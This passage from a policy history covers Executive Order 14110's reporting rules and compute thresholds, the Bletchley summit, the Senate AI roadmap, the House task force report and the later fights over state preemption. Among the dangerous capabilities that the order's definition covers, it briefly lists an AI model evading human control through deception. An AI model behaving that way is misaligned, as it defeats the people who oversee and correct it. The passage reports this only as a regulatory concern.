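The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), limits its reach. Agencies had to carry it out consistently with existing law and only as far as their budgets allowed. It created no rights that anyone could enforce in court, so it did not provide for the kind of lawsuits Hawley wanted. Its definition of an agency also excluded independent regulators, including the FTC, the only body with a plausible way to enforce the company pledges. The order encouraged these regulators to consider certain steps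 but did not require them to.

Within those limits the order was broad. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI models and required the Energy Department to develop tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Other parts dealt with workers, civil rights, the hiring of AI experts and the government's own use of AI. Most of this work produced guidance, which companies did not have to follow.

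The main exception was a requirement that AI developers report to the government. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry and collect information from it for national defence. The order linked AI to that law by describing the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and critical infrastructure.

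The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring the reports. Companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or intended to, would have to report three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

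Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Under a separate emergency law, Biden told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

Biden overstated this part of the order. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said it would make companies prove that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and share independent test results. The reporting section did not require government approval or independent tests, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. A company whose model did badly on a test had to tell the government but could still release the model. The requirement was much weaker than the licensing that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed the month before.

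### The computing threshold

The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by its capabilities. The model had to be general-purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. Safeguards that stop users from accessing these capabilities did not exempt a model.

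A company can't easily tell in advance whether a model will meet that definition. So until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the order applied the reporting rules to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The rules also covered any computing cluster that had its machines in one data centre, linked them with very fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The order therefore used both kinds of threshold Altman had described to Ossoff in May, capability and computing power, with the second as a proxy for the first.

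The figures are easier to grasp as training time. Suppose a company has a cluster exactly at the reporting limit and runs it at full theoretical speed:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the theoretical speed, the cluster would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Training GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates needed a fifth as much computing, would have taken less than six days. The cluster would reach the lower threshold for biological models in about 42 minutes.

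The two reporting duties could also apply separately. A cluster one-fifth as large would be too small to report, but a company that trained a model on it for about five months at 40 percent of capacity would still have to report the model. OpenAI would not have had to report GPT-4 based on computing power alone. The order, like Altman's licensing proposal, was therefore written for the next generation of models. Blumenthal and Hawley used the same 10^26 figure in their 2025 bill.

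### Schumer and Biden on the need for a law

On 26 October, before Executive Order 14110 came out, Schumer said that executive action had limits and that the senators working on legislation planned to meet Biden soon. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the Senate was still months away from taking up a bill, which would build on the order.

Schumer attended the signing four days later. Biden thanked him for having "taken the reins on this issue like no one else could" and said that Congress still needed to act. He also credited Schumer with having developed legislation, though the forum hosts had introduced only the modest Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. Most of the specific laws Biden asked for that day concerned privacy, such as a ban on advertising targeted at children. He did not ask Congress to put the new reporting requirement into law.

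In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, Schumer called the order a massive step forward but said that all executive orders are limited, so Congress had to "augment, expand, and cement" it.

The next day, 31 October, all four hosts met Biden at the White House to discuss an AI bill. They talked about keeping the work bipartisan and increasing research funding, according to Axios' *Inside Schumer's workforce, high-impact AI forums* (2023). Schumer said afterwards, "You can't solve this problem without legislation." Research funding, for example, requires legislation because a president cannot appropriate money. This meeting is the strongest direct link between the forums and the executive branch's work on AI, but it came too late to shape the order, and only two of the nine forums had taken place by then.

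### Bletchley Park

Vice President Kamala Harris left for Britain the day after the signing to attend the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The British government had called the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening day. As James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, the United States and China both agreed to it, which was probably its most notable feature. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The signatories also encouraged developers to be open about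 how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration did not legally bind the countries or the companies. Fewer countries would probably have signed it if it had named a testing standard or a penalty.

On the second day a smaller group issued a statement on safety testing, which recognised the importance of governments and AI developers working together to test the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom) and the European Union, but not China. The companies in the group were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They include all seven companies that made pledges in July but none of the eight that did so in September.

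This arrangement was still voluntary, but it went beyond the White House pledges, which had not given any government a role in testing models. Governments also needed people who could do the testing. Britain was about to turn its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and Harris announced an American counterpart on the summit's first day (Miller, 2023, *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!*). The US AI Safety Institute would be part of NIST, which was already responsible for writing testing guidelines under the executive order.

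The White House consulted Britain and 19 other countries while developing the company pledges, and said the pledges were meant to complement the Bletchley Park summit. Executive Order 14110 then directed the State Department to encourage allies to support similar commitments from companies. At the signing, Harris said she wanted America's domestic measures to serve as a model for international action.

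### The same day in Washington

The third and fourth forums met on 1 November, the first day of the summit, but their discussions had little in common with the summit's. The summit focused on frontier models, and its organisers had planned demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The third forum was about work. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United argued that hospitals were using algorithms to replace nurses' judgment, and that employers should have to show that such technology was safe and fair. Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said beforehand that he would explain why major effects on employment were unlikely.

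The fourth forum covered uses of AI in areas such as banking, health care, housing and policing. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned senators that some products, such as software that rates job applicants from video, don't appear to work for anyone. That problem doesn't depend on how powerful a model is, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would not identify such products.

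Of the companies in the Bletchley testing statement, only Microsoft and Google also had speakers at the two forums. Microsoft sent its senior director of education policy, and Google sent its head of product for responsible AI. The eighth forum, held five weeks later, covered long-term risks and was much closer to the summit in its subject and its guests, who included people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

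Senators were busy with votes on a spending package. The afternoon session drew mostly staff, plus the four hosts and about ten other senators over its two hours, according to an attendee's estimate in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

Miller found that there was not much discussion of the executive order, then two days old, at the fourth forum. Stoyanovich, the New York University computer scientist, had worried that it would dominate the conversation. She told Miller that "it did not at all", because most of the order was still very general and people at the forum were making more concrete points.

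Miller lists the order among the issues discussed at the fifth forum, a week later. For the ninth, on national security, the Brennan Center for Justice submitted a written statement describing the exemptions that the order and an earlier law gave intelligence and defence agencies. The American Civil Liberties Union similarly objected to a "two-tiered approach", with strong safeguards for most agencies and sweeping exceptions for national security agencies. This was useful advice for Congress, which can write rules for agencies that a president has exempted.

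The forums were connected to the executive order through the White House meeting and some of the later discussions. The public record shows that the forums and the Bletchley Park summit had a date and some companies in common, but it shows no exchange between them.

### What became of them

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was item (ggg) in a list of revocations, according to a note to the US Code on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The revocation ended the legal basis for the duty to report large training runs after less than 15 months. Later that month, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order, according to the Federal Register (2025). Schumer had been right that the order needed legislation to make it last, because Trump could not have removed a reporting requirement in a statute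 the same way.

Britain and the United States kept their AI safety institutes but dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute, which the Senate roadmap had asked Congress to fund, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center stayed within NIST and remained responsible for testing models through voluntary agreements with their developers. Both governments thus kept the capacity to test models, which was the most practical result of the Bletchley week.

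Trump's review covered actions taken under the executive order, which came after the company pledges. Congress has not passed a law on testing or reporting for frontier models, so by their own terms the pledges should still be in force in 2026. But the text does not specify whose regulations would end them. The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents since August 2025, and a company that sells in Europe could argue that these rules cover much of what it pledged.

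The pledges apply only to models stronger than GPT-4. No model on the market met that condition in July 2023, but all the leading models of 2026 do. However, the administration that collected the pledges has left office, and to enforce them the FTC would have to decide that breaking a promise from 2023 deceives customers today.

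## The Senate roadmap and the House task force report

The company pledges and Executive Order 14110 did not need approval from Congress. The AI Insight Forums were meant to lead to laws, but their main product was a 31-page report, which Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young released on 15 May 2024 and called a roadmap. A House task force published a much longer report that December.

The roadmap and the task force report contain only advice, mostly to congressional committees, which were free to ignore it. Unlike a bill, neither contains the text of a proposed law that would become binding if both chambers passed it and the president signed it.

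### What the roadmap took from the forums

The eight policy sections of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cover the same subjects as the second to ninth forums. The roadmap's most definite recommendation is that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, roughly ten times what it was then spending on non-defence AI research. The group's four senators asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency funding to close the gap. The money would pay for research across federal agencies, prize programmes for hard technical problems, and AI testing at NIST, including the new US AI Safety Institute.

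The $32 billion figure predates the forums. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body set up by Congress, recommended reaching that level by 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Ylli Bajraktari was its executive director. Both attended the first forum, and Bajraktari returned for the second. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks at the Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, Schumer concluded that American leadership on AI "can't be done on the cheap". The forums gave the commission's target new support, partly from the people who had set it. The roadmap dropped the 2026 deadline and asked for the money "as soon as possible".

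The senators also supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed what it should cover, including how much data companies may collect, what rights consumers have over it, and how data brokers operate. They did not mention the two questions that had blocked such a law for years: whether it should replace state privacy laws and whether individuals could sue under it.

Forum participants had proposed several ways to decide which AI systems need oversight, including the computing power used in training and the system's purpose. The senators preferred a "capabilities-focused" approach, in which the rules depend on what a system can do. A small model that could help someone make a pathogen would face stricter rules than a large one that could not. Altman had also said he preferred a capability threshold at the May 2023 hearing. This approach only works if tests can reliably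 reveal a model's capabilities, so the senators suggested that committees look for proxy measures in the meantime, much as the executive order had used computing power.

### How little it settled

The wording of the roadmap's requests shows how far the four senators were willing to go. They asked committees to "develop legislation" against AI-generated child abuse material, for example, but on more contested subjects they mostly asked committees to study the issue. In the section on transparency and copyright, five of the nine requests begin with "consider", three with "review" and one with "evaluate".

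The roadmap asks committees to consider "whether there is a need for legislation" on the use of a person's voice and likeness. The actors' union and the Motion Picture Association had already moved past that question at the seventh forum, where they argued over the wording of the draft NO FAKES Act.

The roadmap's section on AI risk makes six requests of committees, only one of them for legislation, to promote research on managing risks. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when a requirement to test systems before release might be justified. A committee that followed this advice would have to write the framework and apply it to real models before it started on a bill. In the meantime, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed "industry standards", which companies have a large part in writing.

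Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, released eight months earlier, was much firmer, but the roadmap does not take up its licences or its oversight body. On liability, the roadmap calls for committees to consider whether developers and users need additional or clearer standards. It improves on the framework in one way, by identifying what a threshold should measure, since the framework never explained what made a model "sophisticated".

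The advice on artificial general intelligence was even weaker. The senators asked committees to define the term, estimate how likely the technology was and how dangerous it would be, and base a policy on the answers. But the experts at the eighth forum had disagreed widely on these questions, so a committee that waited for an agreed estimate might never write a policy.

### The charge that it favoured industry

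Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, responded to the roadmap with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that industry had too much influence on the Senate's process and that Congress already knew enough about harms such as discrimination and surveillance to regulate them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had attended the second forum, compared the roadmap to recycled work a student hands in for a passing grade.

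Business groups were happier with the roadmap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for American companies, counted more than 80 recommendations and said it had long championed many of them, such as funding for a national AI research resource. This fits the critics' complaint that industry got much of what it asked for, while the groups that wanted binding rules got requests for further study. It doesn't prove that companies wrote the roadmap, since many university researchers also wanted the research resource.

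The senators replied, in effect, that writing the laws was the committees' job. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the senators meant their recommendations as a starting point. According to Fortune (2024), the four senators were pitching their ideas to committees, which would then try to work out what was possible.

This defence explains why the roadmap contains no legal text, but not why it is so much firmer about spending than about safeguards. Spending also has to go through a committee, yet the senators gave the Appropriations Committee a dollar figure. They could have told the Commerce Committee that developers of the most capable models should have to test them before release, and left the details to its members.

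A more likely explanation is that the roadmap covered only what two Democrats and two Republicans could all support. Few senators object to research money for their own states, while almost any rule for AI companies has opponents. Seeking consensus therefore favoured industry's priorities even if no lobbyist influenced the text.

On the day the roadmap came out, Klobuchar's Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections. The best known would have banned deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates. Klobuchar had introduced it the day before the first forum, so it did not originate in the forums. None of the three bills became law.

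### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, created the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in February 2024, two months after the last forum. They chose two Californians to lead it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, studied computer science.

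The task force had 12 members from each party, drawn from 20 House committees. They consulted more than 100 experts in discussions and roundtables, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership in* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The task force also worked with the committees of jurisdiction on its report, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Hakeem Jeffries's office.

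The House task force report came out on 17 December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. It is 253 pages long, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) lists some of the principles behind it. One was to identify whether an AI issue is new. For example, lending law may already forbid a bank's algorithm from discriminating against borrowers, so Congress should check before writing another rule.

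Two other principles shaped the advice more. The task force wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing medical AI and financial regulators overseeing AI in banking. It also wanted Congress to proceed in small steps, because the technology was changing too fast for one law to settle everything. IBM's Christina Montgomery had made a similar case for relying on existing regulators in May 2023.

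This approach suits Congress, since a narrow bill can go to one committee and avoid a fight over jurisdiction. Its weakness, as Hirono had pointed out to Montgomery, is that a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector. A bank regulator can check how a bank uses a model, but it has no reason to ask whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. The House report has chapters on agriculture and small business but none devoted to the risks of the most advanced models, while the roadmap has at least a short section on them.

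### How the two processes compared

The task force had broader political backing. Schumer had started the Senate effort himself and chosen three colleagues to join him, whereas the leaders of both parties in the House set up the task force and appointed its members. Its members came from 20 committees, so it also had more direct contact with the people who would write the bills. Schumer had the advantage of controlling the Senate's schedule, but the roadmap contained nothing for him to schedule beyond bills that other senators had already written.

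Neither process was very open, although many of the written statements from the forums are public. The task force drew less anger over secrecy, probably because it never brought Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman together in one meeting.

CRA called the House report similar to the Senate roadmap. Both documents put innovation first and favored voluntary standards over licensing. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described the House proposals as focused on the global race for leadership in AI. The House was more cautious than the Senate on privacy. The task force recommended that privacy laws apply generally and not single out particular technologies, but it did not join the four senators in calling for a comprehensive law.

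There is no good evidence that the task force drew on the forums. In describing their evidence, Lieu and Obernolte mention only their own meetings. Some of the resemblance between the roadmap and the report may come from older proposals that members of both chambers already supported, such as the national AI research resource.

The House report also came late, 17 days before the Congress that had commissioned it ended on 3 January 2025, when every unfinished bill expired. Republicans then took control of the Senate and the White House. Lieu and Obernolte did not introduce their American Leadership in AI Act until April 2026. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals based on the report.

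### What became of the recommendations

The clearest case of a recommendation becoming law concerns intimate deepfakes. The four senators had supported "consideration of legislation" on them, and in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

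Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, a month after the roadmap, but the forums were probably not the main reason for it. Cruz built his case for the bill around Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had spread fake nude images of her. Klobuchar had taken part in the fifth forum, but she had been working on a law against non-consensual intimate images for years.

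The national AI research resource has a stronger connection to the forum hosts and has had less success. It would give university researchers and small companies access to computing power and data that only large companies can normally afford. In July 2023, Heinrich, Rounds and Young sponsored the CREATE AI Act, which would make the resource permanent. The forums came later, so they cannot have inspired the bill, but its sponsors used the roadmap to promote it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it did not become law. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot version of the resource since January 2024, initially under Biden's executive order. Lieu and Obernolte's 2026 bill would also expand access to shared research resources, but Congress has not passed it.

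Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law either. The roadmap supported one but did not address the difficult questions of whether it should replace state privacy laws and whether people could sue over violations. Five weeks earlier, in April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the main Senate and House committees responsible for privacy, had released a compromise draft that would have replaced most state privacy laws but let people sue over some violations. House Republican leaders objected, and McMorris Rodgers cancelled her committee's vote in June.

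No federal law requires companies to test advanced models before release. The bill on this subject with the closest link to the forums was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Young introduced it with Cantwell, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn in April 2024, between the last forum and the roadmap. The timing and Young's role make it plausible that the forums had some influence on the bill. It did not pass, and it would have kept the institute's testing voluntary. Lieu and Obernolte's bill would also rely on voluntary standards.

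Congress also did not approve the emergency funding, the roadmap's most specific request. The intimate deepfake proposal was the only one of these proposals that became law. It was narrow, the conduct it banned had identifiable victims, and hardly anyone wanted to defend that conduct.

### The fight over state laws

While Congress debated, states passed their own laws. California in September 2025 and New York in December 2025 began requiring the largest AI developers, by law, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state laws led to a dispute over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

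In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

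Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot follow dozens of different rulebooks, and that small companies would struggle the most. The argument has some appeal for Democrats too. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that Lieu, who helps lead a new House Democratic commission on AI, asked whether the industry wanted rules "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. Opponents worry that Congress will remove the state rules and replace them with weaker ones or none at all, though they do not necessarily object to a national standard.

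In June 2026 Obernolte proposed a compromise with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had not served on the task force. Their draft bill would pre-empt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A time limit makes pre-emption easier to accept, because states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing more, but three years is a long time in AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

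A coalition of advocacy groups took the opposite position in September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states set stricter rules. The groups regarded these as minimum demands, which leaves little room for a deal with anyone who supports a federal law mainly to get rid of state ones.

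Pre-emption is now one of the main obstacles to a general AI law. When the forums met in 2023, few states had significant AI laws and senators could leave pre-emption aside, as the roadmap did. The House task force gave it a chapter but recommended only that Congress study existing rules. Now that states have significant laws, a federal bill has to settle whether to override them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so either side can block one it dislikes.

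Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Lawmakers had also become more willing to regulate AI development, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that the process might not be quick.

### Back to Schumer

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and AI became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer, complaining that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). His plan included mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a bipartisan joint committee on AI (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan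 in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a plan to regulate AI from the new leader's first day and suggested a select committee that could "complement" the existing ones. The Working Group had used the same word in 2024 to describe its own purpose. A permanent committee could do more than the forums did, because it would have its own staff and could keep working after initial interest faded. But unless the Senate also gave it authority over bills, it would still have to persuade other committees to act.

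Schumer won the vote for majority leader, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), and will again control the Senate's schedule from January 2027. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto any bill they passed.
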